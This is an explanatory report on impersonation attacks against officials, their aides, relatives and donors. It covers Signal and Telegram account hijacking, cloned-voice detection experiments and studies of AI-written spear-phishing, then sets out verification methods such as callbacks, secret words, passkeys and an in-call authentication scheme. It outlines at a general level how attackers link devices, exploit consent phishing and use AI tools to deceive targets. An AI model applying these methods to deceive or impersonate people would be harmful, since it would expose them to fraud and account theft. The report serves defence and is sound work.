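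Of the year's warnings, this one most closely fits the practice of approaching the people around an official. An attacker with access to a spouse's email account can read any travel plans and family news in it and send messages from the spouse's real address. Iranian hackers did something similar with a former adviser's account in 2024. According to the FBI's title, the attackers gained access to accounts, which supports stage three, but without figures it is impossible to tell how often they succeeded. The FBI didn't report anyone using a relative's account to send an official a false message.

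### Wire, Signal and the limits of a new app

According to CyberInsider (2026), Klöckner urged members of parliament in a letter dated April 24 to switch to Wire, a messaging app that the Bundestag administration already provided. Users register with an email address that others can't see, so an attacker can't find them from a list of phone numbers. But parliamentary email addresses are easy to guess, as critics quoted in heise online's *Digital Sovereignty* pointed out, and attackers could use them to phish for Wire passwords.

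A government version called Wire Bund admits only authorised devices, which should make it much harder for attackers to secretly link their own. It is also approved for the lowest level of classified material. But an app for authorised users is a poor substitute for Signal when a minister wants to reach a local party official, a journalist or an old friend.

Klöckner could only recommend the change. The German constitution guarantees members of parliament their independence, including in their choice of equipment, and the parliamentary groups run their own IT. Steiner explains that this arrangement also protects parliament from the government it oversees, since some members would object to letting the domestic intelligence service scan their inboxes.

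Reports differ on whether Andrea Lindholz, a senior conservative and a deputy speaker of the Bundestag, wanted to ban Signal. heise online reported that she called for a ban for members and staff. An AFP story carried by the Inquirer cited Politico as reporting that she had ruled out a complete ban and that officials were considering restrictions on Signal's desktop version on parliamentary computers.

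In June, France reported a compromise of Tchap, the state's own messaging service. Its cybersecurity agency had detected the compromise after someone impersonated an account there. According to CERT-EU, the intruder could not read private encrypted chats, and any exposure was limited to unencrypted public rooms.

Signal also promised changes. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, told Der Spiegel that users would see extra warnings when an unknown number first contacted them, and could no longer accept a new contact with one click. This should help against attackers who pose as support staff, since they write from unknown numbers, but it would do little against messages from a friend's hijacked account, because the friend's number is already familiar.

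### From support staff to friends

By autumn, some attackers were posing as people their targets knew. In mid-October the French lawyer Guillaume Champeau published a message that seemed to come from a good friend he often discussed politics with. Other messages used the name of Pour l'Ukraine, a French pro-Ukraine group. Le Monde reported that the targets included three of its own journalists and a member of the National Assembly. Hock (2026), in *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger*, reported on November 25 that the campaign had reached Germany, where about half a dozen journalists received Signal messages in the name of a German colleague.

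This time the attackers sent messages on Signal to gain access to the targets' accounts on Telegram, another messaging app. The links in the messages led to pages designed to get people to add the attackers' device to their Telegram accounts. A target who checked the list of linked devices in Signal would have found nothing wrong.

An organisation that examined some of the messages and websites for CORRECTIV found that the French attacks and the one in the German journalist's name used the same servers and custom program. A related website asked visitors to vote on children's drawings about Ukraine. Ukraine's cybersecurity agency had told CORRECTIV in March that UNC5792 often uses fake votes of this kind. This suggests that UNC5792 may be responsible, though another group could copy the trick.

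Hock could not establish whether any of these attempts had worked, so they remain at stage one for the access they gained. If the French legislator read the false message, it also reached a decision-maker, which is stage four. In the same weeks, members of the Bundestag were targeted with spyware and mass spam. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Ausschuss befasst sich mit Spyware- und Spam-Bombing-Angriff* (2026) treats these as two different attacks, and neither is evidence about the Signal campaign.

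## Experiments on cloned voices and AI-written messages

Journalists can rarely find out how many people fell for a false message, and the officials who know seldom publish the figure. Researchers can count because they send the messages or play the voices themselves. But a cloned voice raises three separate questions: whether listeners can tell that the speech is synthetic, whether they accept it as a particular person's voice, and whether they do what the caller asks. An answer to one doesn't settle the others.

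A donor may think a minister's voice sounds flat, blame the phone connection and send the money anyway. An aide may hear nothing wrong with a voice but still refuse the request, because the boss would never make it by phone.

### Can people hear that a voice is synthetic?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether 300 people could tell cloned voices from real ones. They used a service from ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings of each person. Participants heard one clip at a time, usually a few seconds long, and labelled it real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Participants correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

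*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which fifty listeners in Britain barely beat guessing when they tried to tell cloned voices from human ones. They heard 40 human voices and clones of the same 40 people, and labelled 62% of the humans and 58% of the clones as human, so they were right about 52% of the time. The usual measure of how well people tell two things apart, d′ (d-prime), is zero when they can't do it. The listeners' d′ was 0.10, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. When the researchers repeated the test with generic AI voices mixed in, d′ for the clones was 0.13. The generic voices, which didn't copy anyone, were much easier to identify as AI.

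The two teams prepared their clips differently, which may explain part of the gap. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the human recordings and the clones. Barrington and colleagues left such sounds in, which may have helped participants recognise real voices. All six recordings that every participant labelled correctly were real, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and "ums". Phone calls have noise of their own, so neither set of clips represents them very well.

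Barrington and colleagues also played longer clips to 30 new people. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech, 77% for unscripted speech and 83% for clips that combined the two. The researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. That is sensible advice, but the experiment didn't test it directly because participants couldn't ask questions. The longer clips also tended to be the unscripted ones, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of unscripted speech.

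A smaller experiment came closer to the content of a fraudulent call. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote the opening lines of four phone scams and had two men and two generic AI voices read them. The 22 participants were right only 37.5% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so they tended to mistake one kind of voice for the other, rather than being unable to tell them apart, as the researchers conclude. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. Because the test used only four voices, the result may be due as much to stiff reading by the two men as to the quality of the AI voices.

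In most other studies, people detected cloned voices somewhat better than chance. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews twelve earlier experiments, many of which reported accuracies between 60% and 80%. According to the review, the choice of cloning software alone can shift accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, so no single figure describes how well people detect clones. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) also reports performance above chance.

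### Do these tests overstate vigilance?

Everyone who labelled these clips knew that some were fake, and in the main tests about half the voices were. An aide who has taken many genuine calls from the boss has no such warning when a fake one comes. Barrington and colleagues note that their participants were concentrating on the voice, and that people in real situations may be less attentive and easier to fool.

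To test the effect of distraction, Gohsen and colleagues had thirty people listen to real and cloned newsreaders, sometimes while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy in telling the real voices from the cloned ones was 68% without the second task and 66% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the same people heard the voices over news footage that didn't show the newsreader, accuracy rose to 75%. This part always came last, so practice may have helped, although the researchers found no significant learning effect earlier in the session.

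This is weak evidence that busy people do as well as idle ones. The digit task was a mild distraction, and 19 of the 30 participants found voices no harder to judge while doing it. More importantly, the distracted listeners still knew that they were looking for fakes, whereas a fake call from the boss depends mostly on the target not being suspicious.

However, the tests remove clues that people use in real life. The lawmakers who detected the Susie Wiles impersonator noticed an unfamiliar number and questions she wouldn't have asked. A participant who hears a stranger read one sentence has neither clue. So people probably listen less closely in real life than in the experiments, but they may detect impostors more often by other means.

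### Do people accept a clone as the person?

This question matters more for impersonation than the first. Barrington and colleagues asked another 304 people to listen to two clips and judge whether the same person was speaking, without telling them that some voices might be synthetic. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) put the same question to 1,290 listeners, who compared recordings of 100 American celebrities with other recordings of the same celebrity, clones of that celebrity's voice, and recordings of other people.

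How often listeners answered "same person":

| Compared with a real recording | Barrington and colleagues (median) | Tang and Groh (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Another real recording of that person | 100% | 69% |
| A clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| A real recording of a similar speaker | 11% | 26% |

The clones seem much less convincing in the second study, but listeners there also took two genuine recordings of one person for different people almost a third of the time. Tang and Groh used excerpts from different interviews and podcasts, and a person's voice changes from one occasion to the next. The two studies nearly agree when the clones are placed on a scale from "similar speaker" at the bottom to "real recording" at the top. A clone got about 81% of the way up that scale in the first study and 77% in the second.

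Most of these listeners didn't know the voices, though. Even when the voices were celebrities', listeners failed to pick the right name for the first speaker in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials. A minister's spouse or chief of staff should be harder to fool, and the few experiments with familiar voices offer some support for this.

Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, recorded pairs of people who knew each other and cloned their voices. The 47 participants who knew the voices rated the clones as less trustworthy than the recordings or about equally trustworthy. Another 47 people, who didn't know the voices, tended to rate the clones higher. The researchers think cloning software may smooth out accents and mannerisms, which strangers like but which makes a friend's voice sound wrong.

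However, people can fail to detect a clone of a voice they know. In one experiment that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed, people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time. They had five possible answers, from "real" to "no idea", so this figure can't be compared with a 50% chance level.

An impersonation may be most convincing to people who know the real person slightly. For *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schaub interviewed seven people about deepfake scams. Most had relied on cues such as a familiar voice and the social situation and hadn't checked who was calling. They more readily believed impersonations of people they knew moderately well. Seven interviews are too few to establish a rate, but the finding fits the cases in Italy and Singapore. A donor who has met a minister twice knows the voice well enough to recognise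 it, but not to notice what an imitation lacks.

Recognising a voice also doesn't automatically make people trust it. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voice of a social media personality and showed it to 65 people who knew that person's work. Several recognised the voice, but the character's trustworthiness ratings weren't significantly closer to the real person's than when it spoke in a stranger's voice. Many complained about its stiff face. Viewers could see that the character wasn't the real person, so the study is weak evidence about phone calls, where the listener sees nothing that contradicts the voice.

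### Why a matching voice is weak proof of identity

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the common idea that a voice is like a fingerprint to Bell Telephone Laboratories, where researchers during the Second World War considered identifying enemy radio operators from pictures of their speech. The Bell researchers' 1944 report was cautious. One person's voice varies with mood, microphone and occasion, and a feature that many speakers share does little to identify which of them is talking.

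Lawrence Kersta dropped most of this caution when he popularised the "voiceprint" in 1962. He reported 99.65% correct identifications in closed-set tests, where the right speaker is always among the candidates. Someone answering a phone can't assume this. Yang and colleagues accept that voices carry information about who is speaking but reject treating each voice as a stable, unique mark.

The strength of a match as evidence depends on how often an impostor would produce one too. It can be written as a ratio:

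P(voice seems to match | real person) ÷ P(voice seems to match | impostor)

A ratio of 1 means the match is no evidence of identity. Tang and Groh's figures give a ratio of about 2.7 (0.69 ÷ 0.26) if the impostor is a similar speaker using their own voice, and about 1.2 (0.69 ÷ 0.59) if the impostor uses a clone.

Suppose an aide gets a strange request and thinks the caller is equally likely to be the boss or an impostor. If any impostor would be a human with a similar voice, a voice that seems to match raises the chance that it is the boss from 50% to 73%. If any impostor would be using a voice clone, the chance rises only to 54%, or to 55% using the medians from Barrington and colleagues. A person who knows the boss's voice well might do better, but nobody has measured by how much on a live call.

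Most calls that seem to come from the boss are genuine because fakes are rare, so an aide can reasonably act on an ordinary request. The voice itself adds little to that confidence, which should weaken when the caller asks for something an impostor would want.

A voice that sounds wrong is also weak evidence of impersonation. Tang and Groh's listeners rejected clones 41% of the time and genuine recordings 31% of the time, so an aide who hung up whenever the boss sounded odd would often end a genuine call.

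Voice-comparison software can give clones like Zyphra's higher similarity scores than it gives real recordings. Tang and Groh tested eleven speech models and found that listeners accepted high-scoring clones less often than the results for real recordings predicted. A high score can therefore exaggerate how convincing a clone is to people. It also can't serve as proof of identity, because clones can reach it too easily.

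### Do people do what the caller asks?

Ashraf argues that defenders should worry more about what people decide to do than about whether they can detect a fake. He cites an experiment in which an AI agent chatted with people for a week and got 46% of them to comply with a request, compared with 18% for human operators. The method resembles the FBI's description of impostors who build rapport before asking for anything, though neither figure measures responses to a single call from a supposed acquaintance.

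Calling people without warning is the best way to learn how they respond to a fraudulent call. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, by Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), reported ten phone-phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university who didn't know about the study beforehand. According to Bhatti and colleagues, people often went along with the calls even after voicing suspicion. If so, teaching people to notice fakes is not enough, because some who notice will comply anyway.

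Those experiments predate good voice cloning. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo and colleagues had an AI system hold live phone conversations with volunteers and try to get sensitive information from them. They gave four groups of volunteers progressively stronger warnings about strangers who ask for such information. Bhatti and colleagues describe the rates of disclosure as substantial. But the volunteers had signed up, watched a video about the scenario and were expecting a call. The researchers also couldn't ask for volunteers' own personal information, so the volunteers had nothing to lose by giving in.

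*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment most like the cases in this field, though it is also among the smallest. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair and used it to call the other from a number that person trusted. They found the combination of voice and number "highly persuasive". Because they had only 14 participants and based their analysis on interviews, they could describe how people experienced such a call but not estimate how often one would succeed. It is also hard to tell how much the voice contributed, because many people would trust a call that showed a relative's name on their phone before they heard a word.

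### AI-written messages, from unsent emails to click rates

In 2023 the researcher Julian Hazell used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to write spear-phishing emails to more than 600 British members of parliament, based on public information about them. He never sent the emails, so his paper, *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, does not show that AI can deceive legislators, though it is often mentioned as evidence of this. It is good evidence about cost. Each email cost a fraction of a cent, whereas before such models an attacker who wanted a separate, researched email for every member of parliament had to pay someone to write them.

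Fredrik Heiding and colleagues did send emails, in a trial published in 2024. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups:

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (ordinary spam) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| An AI system that researched the target and wrote the email | 54% |
| The AI system with human help | 56% |

The AI system matched the experts at much lower cost, which is the trial's most useful result. The exact rates are less certain because each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters.

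It would be a bigger mistake to use 54% as the chance of deceiving a particular aide, the *p* in the probability model at the start. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study and weren't protecting a decision-maker's office. Their employers' filters and security training may not have affected the result. A click is also only the first step in many attacks, such as consent phishing.

Not all of these differences make an aide safer. Many aides have to open documents from people they barely know as part of their job, and they could get into trouble for ignoring a message from a minister. An intelligence service can also try again with a different story. The trial can't show whether the true rate for aides is lower or higher than the volunteers'.

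The more recent *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used the public Instagram posts of 200 people to generate about 18,000 emails, and compared them with some 4,000 real phishing messages. The generated emails were more personal and believable than the real ones, and human readers found them less suspicious. Again, none of the generated emails were sent, so the study did not test whether people would trust one that arrived in their own inbox.

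The comparison also favoured AI, because much real phishing is mass-produced and a tailored email should look better beside it whoever wrote it. A fairer comparison would be with emails from a skilled human who had studied the same target, as in Heiding's trial. The AI emails were also less personalised than the volume of text suggests. The typical email used only one or two true details about its target, and the model made up most of the other names and places. The target's own assistant might notice invented details that a stranger judging the email could miss, as Cardin's staff noticed when the false Kuleba stopped behaving like the man they knew.

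The largest effect in this literature comes from an experiment without AI, published in 2007 and cited by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues. Researchers sent phishing emails to university students, and using information from social networks to make the emails appear to come from friends raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. Students aren't ministers' aides, but the comparison isolates what an impostor gains by posing as someone the target knows, and that gain is much larger than any difference between human and AI writing in Heiding's trial.

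### Which links in the chain researchers have tested

| Link | Evidence from experiments | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The target answers or clicks | Unannounced calls at a university, emails to volunteers | No trial on officials' aides, relatives or donors |
| The target believes the impostor is a particular person | Judgments of short recordings, mostly of unfamiliar voices | Live conversation with a clone of someone the target knows |
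| The target gives up information or access | Calls to volunteers, emails to students | Targets with official secrets or accounts to lose |
| The target passes a false message to the official | None of these experiments | The whole link |
| The official changes a decision | None of these experiments | The whole link |

The last two links are hard to test ethically, because doing so could mean, for example, lying to a senator's friends about a treaty to see whether the senator changes their vote.

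Researchers could learn something without lying, though, as Kalla and Broockman did with congressional offices. In a similar experiment, they could give offices accurate information about a minor bill, either directly or through an adviser who had agreed to pass it on, and record whether each office checked it and what it did next. This would give the first measurement of how much more likely offices are to act on a claim when someone the official trusts delivers it, and how often anyone checks it first, although it would not show how often impostors succeed.

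## How to verify a caller or sender

A familiar voice barely raises the chance that a caller is genuine, so people need a way to check that doesn't depend on the voice. Official advice has increasingly recommended such checks since 2024, though some agencies still tell people to listen for signs of a fake voice.

### From listening to checking

In *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), the FBI told people to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice, and to look for flaws in videos, such as distorted hands. It also told them to agree on a secret word with their families, and to hang up and call back on a number they had looked up themselves. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American financial regulator, repeated the advice about listening in *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud*.

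In its May and December 2025 warnings about people posing as senior officials, the FBI still advised people to listen closely to tell a known contact from a clone, "as they can sound nearly identical". If they do, close listening won't help much. Listening for word choice makes more sense than listening for tone, because a clone copies a voice without its owner's habits of speech. Some people noticed that Susie Wiles's impostor was too formal, but an attacker who had read her messages could copy her phrasing too.

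Listening is still useful because a voice that sounds wrong is reason enough to make a two-minute check, but a convincing voice doesn't justify skipping the check.

After someone impersonated Marco Rubio, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, advised people to contact the supposed sender wherever they normally talk. Its advice did not include listening for signs of a fake voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) goes further and proposes treating everything people see or hear as potentially fake until someone verifies it. Taken literally, this would require an aide to verify every call from their boss. It is more practical to consider what the caller or sender is requesting, and to verify whenever acting on a fake request would do serious harm.

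### Calling back, and why it fails inside a hijacked account

To call back, the recipient ends the conversation, calls a number they had before the request arrived, and asks about the request. It doesn't matter how convincing the impostor's voice was, because the impostor is no longer on the line.

Impostors try to stop people from calling to verify who they are. In *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), the FBI describes callers who keep people on the phone for the whole scam or tell them not to talk to family, banks or police. It warns people not to use contact details that the caller provides. Looking up a number online is safer, but criminals have made fake copies of the FBI's complaint site. Using a saved contact or the office's own directory avoids both problems.

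A callback also fails if it goes through an account the attacker controls. Suppose an aide receives a strange request from a colleague's real Signal account and writes back, "Is this really you?" The attacker can answer yes. After a full takeover, a call through the app may also reach the attacker, who can answer with a cloned voice. If the attacker is using a hidden linked device, the real owner might see the aide's question on their own phone, but the attacker may reply first.

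An ordinary phone call to the colleague's number would usually work, because the attacker has taken over the messaging account, not the phone line. The call could fail if the attacker had also stolen the phone or gained control of the number. The FBI and CISA recommend verifying odd requests through a separate channel, even when they come from a friend. They also recommend that group chat members check duplicate or suspicious participants outside the app.

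The evidence that callbacks work comes from individual cases. Senator Cardin's staff asked the State Department and learned that their caller was not Dmytro Kuleba, but only after the meeting. Nobody seems to have measured how often officials' staff make such checks, or how often an impostor talks them out of it.

### Secret words and private questions

A secret word helps when there is no time to call back. Two people choose it in person, and whoever receives a suspicious call asks for it. If the recipient says it first, an impostor can repeat it.

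A code word fails if someone forgets it under stress or an attacker learns it. Writing it in a chat is a bad idea because anyone who later gets into the account may be able to read it. People should choose a new word after using the old one on a channel they don't trust.

Most support for secret words comes from expert opinion and anecdotes. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports a marketing professor's recommendation that every family have one. An interviewee in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026) said that her family adopted code words after fake emergency calls reached older people she knew. One of her neighbours had lost $15,000. The interviewee did not describe anyone using a code word to stop a call.

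Asking about something only the real person would know requires no preparation. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, reports that in July 2024 an executive at the carmaker received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The messages mentioned a big acquisition and asked for discretion. The number and profile picture were unfamiliar. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* also describes the unfamiliar number and the pressure to sign a nondisclosure agreement at once.

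In a live call, the impostor convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. He said he was using another phone because the deal was confidential, and that the deal required a currency-hedge transaction. The executive began to notice that the caller's intonation was slightly mechanical. When he said, "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

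It was a good question because the answer was recent, easy for Vigna to remember and hard for others to find. Traditional security questions are much worse. The interviewee whose family adopted code words also gave false answers to such questions, because other people could find the true ones in obituaries or public databases. False answers are harder to guess, but people who forget them can lock themselves out.

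The Ferrari question would also have failed if Vigna had recommended the book on WhatsApp and the attacker had been reading his messages. Asking about an in-person conversation is safer. Such questions work best on a live call, because an impersonator exchanging voice notes has time to look for the answer.

The case has limits as evidence. The story comes from unnamed people, and Ferrari declined to comment. The executive was already suspicious, so he might have refused the request anyway. The question ended the call quickly, but one success can't show how often the method works.

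### A second approver

For a payment or a sensitive document, an office can require approval from someone who did not receive the original request and who checks with the supposed sender independently. If each of two people misses one fake in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if the second trusts the first, they will still miss one in ten.

A rule requiring two approvers fails when the attacker reaches both through the same channel. Lepido recalls a multinational company that lost HK$200 million (about $26 million) after a video call in Hong Kong with fake versions of its chief financial officer and other people. Whoever controlled the call controlled all of the fake participants, so their presence was not independent confirmation. A second approver should therefore not join the suspicious call or consult anyone in the suspicious chat.

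### What Signal's keys can and can't verify

Signal encrypts messages with a key that belongs to the recipient, which the sender's app gets from a server. Trail of Bits (2026), a security company that audits Signal's system, explains that a compromised server could provide a false key, which would make the sender encrypt messages to the attacker. Two people can detect this by comparing the safety number that Signal displays for their chat, in person or through another trusted channel. Almost nobody made this comparison, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are*.

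On August 11, 2026, Signal introduced automatic key verification. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) describes it as giving the same assurance as comparing safety numbers by hand, without a meeting or another channel. The user opens a contact's profile, views the safety number and selects automatic verification. According to Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?*, this works only when Signal has the contact's phone number, so some people still have to compare numbers by hand.

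Both checks protect a conversation from eavesdroppers, but they don't identify the person at the other end. Signal warns in *What is a safety number?* that the number "does not verify anyone's identity". Someone who opens an account in Rubio's name has a valid key, so a successful check would show only that nobody was intercepting the conversation with the impostor.

The checks are only partly useful against hijacked accounts. Adding a hidden linked device doesn't change the safety number, so contacts see nothing unusual when they check it. A full takeover usually changes the number, and if a contact had marked the old safety number as verified, Signal makes them approve the change before they can send another message. They can use that pause to phone the account's owner. But most changes happen because someone has a new phone or reinstalled the app. Techlore, a privacy education site, advises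 people to tell important contacts before switching phones, which makes an unannounced change more suspicious.

### Passkeys and the permission problem

Phishing-resistant sign-in prevents some account hijackings. It usually uses a passkey, a cryptographic key that replaces the password and that the user's device will use only with the genuine site. Someone who lands on a fake Google page, like the one that caught John Podesta's staff, has no password to type in. One-time codes offer less protection because an impostor can talk the user into reading them out.

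In April 2026 the NCSC (2026) recommended passkeys to politicians and other people at high risk, and noted that WhatsApp and Signal support them. It also recommended two-step verification, which Signal calls Registration Lock, and regularly checking the list of linked devices. Signal advises users to remove any device they don't recognise, and to remove all linked devices if in doubt.

Passkeys don't stop consent phishing, which relies on permissions the user grants, not on stolen logins. The FBI explains that OAuth, the standard behind these permissions, was designed to let applications request access without seeing the user's login details. Passkeys also can't stop a user from scanning a code that links an attacker's device to the user's account. And a passkey protects only its owner's account, so an aide who has one still can't tell who sent a voice note.

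### Caller ID, and a code hidden in the call

Impostors can make a false number appear on a phone's screen. To make this harder, American regulators require phone companies to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call, along with one of three ratings that show how confident it is that the caller has the right to use that number.

*CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) lists the system's weaknesses: older phone networks can strip out the signature, many countries don't take part, and recipients can't easily see the ratings. More importantly for impersonation, the signature identifies the phone company, not the speaker, so an impostor calling from their own number can get the best rating.

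Caller-ID authentication doesn't cover messaging apps. A Signal or WhatsApp voice note travels over the internet as encrypted data, so no phone company handles it as a call or signs the sender's number. The name on the screen comes from the app or the recipient's contacts. In many of the cases since 2025, impostors used such apps from the start or quickly moved the conversation to one.

Rabhi and colleagues designed CallShield to authenticate the caller's phone through the sound of the call itself. Two people who trust each other first share a secret key. During a call, their phones then exchange signals hidden in the speech:

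1. The caller's phone sends a signal to start the check.
2. The recipient's phone replies with a challenge, made up of a new random number *N* and a session number *S*.
3. The caller's phone combines the challenge with the secret key *K* and sends back the result.
4. The recipient's phone does the same calculation. If the results match, it sends a signal to confirm.

The response in step three is the first 128 bits of HMAC(*K*, *N*‖*S*), where HMAC is a standard cryptographic function and ‖ means that the two numbers are joined. Without *K*, an attacker has no practical way to calculate the right response, however good the cloned voice is. Replaying an old call doesn't help, because the challenge is different each time.

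The check is slow because CallShield hides only 25 bits in each second of speech. The challenge and response are 128 bits each, but error correction expands each one to 511 bits, so each takes about 20 seconds to send. The extra bits are necessary because, at the default signal strength, the receiving phone reads about 92% of bits correctly on clean audio. It would get about 41 of the 511 wrong, and the error correction can repair up to 55.

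Rabhi and colleagues tested the system on recorded phone conversations sent through a simulated line. On clean audio, it authenticated 86% of genuine calls on the first attempt and 99.2% with retries. The success rate stayed at or above 95% when they distorted a fifth of the audio. The full process took 63 seconds on average. The system never accepted a caller who lacked the key.

Those are good results for a prototype, but even a 0.8% failure rate could be a nuisance. If one call in a thousand is fake, then out of 100,000 calls CallShield would reject all 100 fakes and about 800 genuine calls, so about eight out of nine rejections would be false alarms. Staff might learn to ignore rejections. An office would need to treat a failed check as a reason to call back, not as proof of an impostor.

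CallShield also hasn't been tested in a real office or on a real phone network. It authenticates the phone that holds the key, so a thief who could use that phone would pass the check. It works only in live conversations, because a recorded voice note can't respond to a new challenge.

### Which measures work against which route

| Measure | Impostor poses as the official | Impostor poses as an intermediary | Attacker uses a real account |
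|---|---|---|---|
| Callback to a known number | Works if the target can reach the official or office | Works if the official has the intermediary's real number | Works by ordinary phone, fails inside the account |
| Secret word | Works for relatives and close staff who have agreed on one | Works for the same people | Works unless the attacker has found the word |
| Private question | Works best for people who know the official well | Works best for relatives and old colleagues | Fails if the answer is in old messages |
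| Second approver | Works if the approver checks separately | Works if the approver checks separately | Fails if the approver checks through the account |
| Signal key verification | Doesn't identify the impostor | Doesn't identify the impostor | May reveal a full takeover, but not a linked device |
| Passkey | Protects the target's account from fake sign-in pages | Protects the official's account from fake sign-in pages | Prevents some takeovers, but not consent phishing |
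| Caller-ID authentication | May expose a false number on a phone call | May expose a false number on a phone call | No help with messaging or email accounts |
| CallShield | Could work on live calls between paired phones | Could work on live calls between paired phones | No help with written messages or voice notes |

The callback is the best general choice because it works against all three routes and needs no new technology. The others are useful additions, especially passkeys, which can prevent an attacker from taking over a real account.

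### An urgent voice note from the minister

Suppose an aide receives a voice note on a messaging app that sounds like the minister. The speaker wants an introduction to a business figure the aide knows, and wants a confidential briefing paper sent right away. Both requests are plausible, but the FBI says impostors have asked for introductions and for copies of sensitive personal documents. The aide should therefore check that the minister sent the note, even if it came from the minister's usual account.

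| Who checks | What they check | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| The aide | Whether the minister made both requests | A phone call to the number in the office directory |
| The chief of staff, if the minister doesn't answer | The same | A call to someone who is with the minister, who asks in person |
| The official responsible for the document | Whether the minister asked for it and how it may be sent | A separate call to the minister's office |
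| The business figure | Whether the introduction is real | A call to the aide or office on a number they already have |

The aide shouldn't reply to the note before phoning the minister, because an impostor would learn from the reply that the approach was working. On the phone, the aide should ask "What do you need from me?" rather than "Did you send me a message?", because a busy minister who had sent a different message that morning might say yes to the second question.

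If the minister can't be reached, the office delays the introduction. A delay of a few hours rarely does serious harm, whereas the business figure may trust an impostor for a long time. The document is harder to delay because the minister may really need it for a meeting. The chief of staff can approve sending it through the office's normal document system, which is open only to the minister and authorised staff, but not through the chat where the request arrived. That way, the minister still gets the document if the request was genuine, and an impostor can't get it without also breaking into that system.

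If nobody who can approve the request is available, the aide sends nothing. The office should make this rule in advance, so that a junior employee doesn't have to decide alone whether to disappoint the minister.

If the minister denies sending the note, the aide keeps the note and tells the security staff, who warn colleagues through another channel. If the note came from the minister's real account, the minister also checks for unfamiliar linked devices and assumes that someone else may have read the account's messages. The business figure needs a warning too, since the impostor may contact them directly next.

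### Relatives and donors without security staff

The FBI tells people who are unsure about a message to contact their security officials. Relatives and donors usually don't have security officials, and even people who do may not want to report a message that could really be from a friend.

Relatives can do most of what the aide did. They can agree on a secret word with the official in person, save the official's real numbers, and choose another relative or a trusted aide to call when the official doesn't answer. If the official seems to be writing from a new number, relatives should confirm it through the old one, as the FBI recommends. When an unknown account sends a message request, the NCSC suggests calling first to find out who sent it.

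A minister's office can give donors the name and number of one staff member at their first real meeting, since a donor who has met the minister only twice is unlikely to have agreed on a secret word with them. Anyone without such a contact can call the main number listed on the office's official website and ask staff to confirm the request. The person who answers must know how to handle these calls, because a donor who is told only that the minister's calls are private still can't tell whether the request was real.

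In the Italian and Singaporean frauds, the impostors discouraged this kind of check by insisting on secrecy. An office can tell donors in advance that they may always call to confirm a request, even a confidential one. A donor can then treat any order not to call as a sign of fraud.

### What an office will never ask for

An office can also publish a list of things its staff will never request. People who know the list can reject any request on it without working out who sent it, so this works even against a perfect voice clone or a hijacked account.

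The U.S. Department of Justice's *Beware of Scammers* (2026) promises that staff of the department's Criminal Division will not use text messages, Signal, WhatsApp or Telegram to ask the public for money or threaten to freeze bank accounts. This promise is a good model because it is specific about channels and requests, which makes it easy to apply.

Vaguer promises are harder to check a caller against. New Zealand's NCSC wrote in *Scammers impersonating the NCSC* (2026) that it "does not generally" phone people without warning, which leaves room for an impostor to claim an exception. The agency avoided this problem by also telling people not to answer or return the calls.

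A legislator's office could promise never to ask for a verification code or recovery key, a transfer to a private or foreign account, or a secret payment. It could also promise that staff will never object to a callback. Promising never to ask for introductions or opinions would be less realistic, because officials routinely ask for those. Nor can the office promise never to ask for money, since campaigns ask donors for it. Impostors can therefore get around these promises by asking for something they don't cover.

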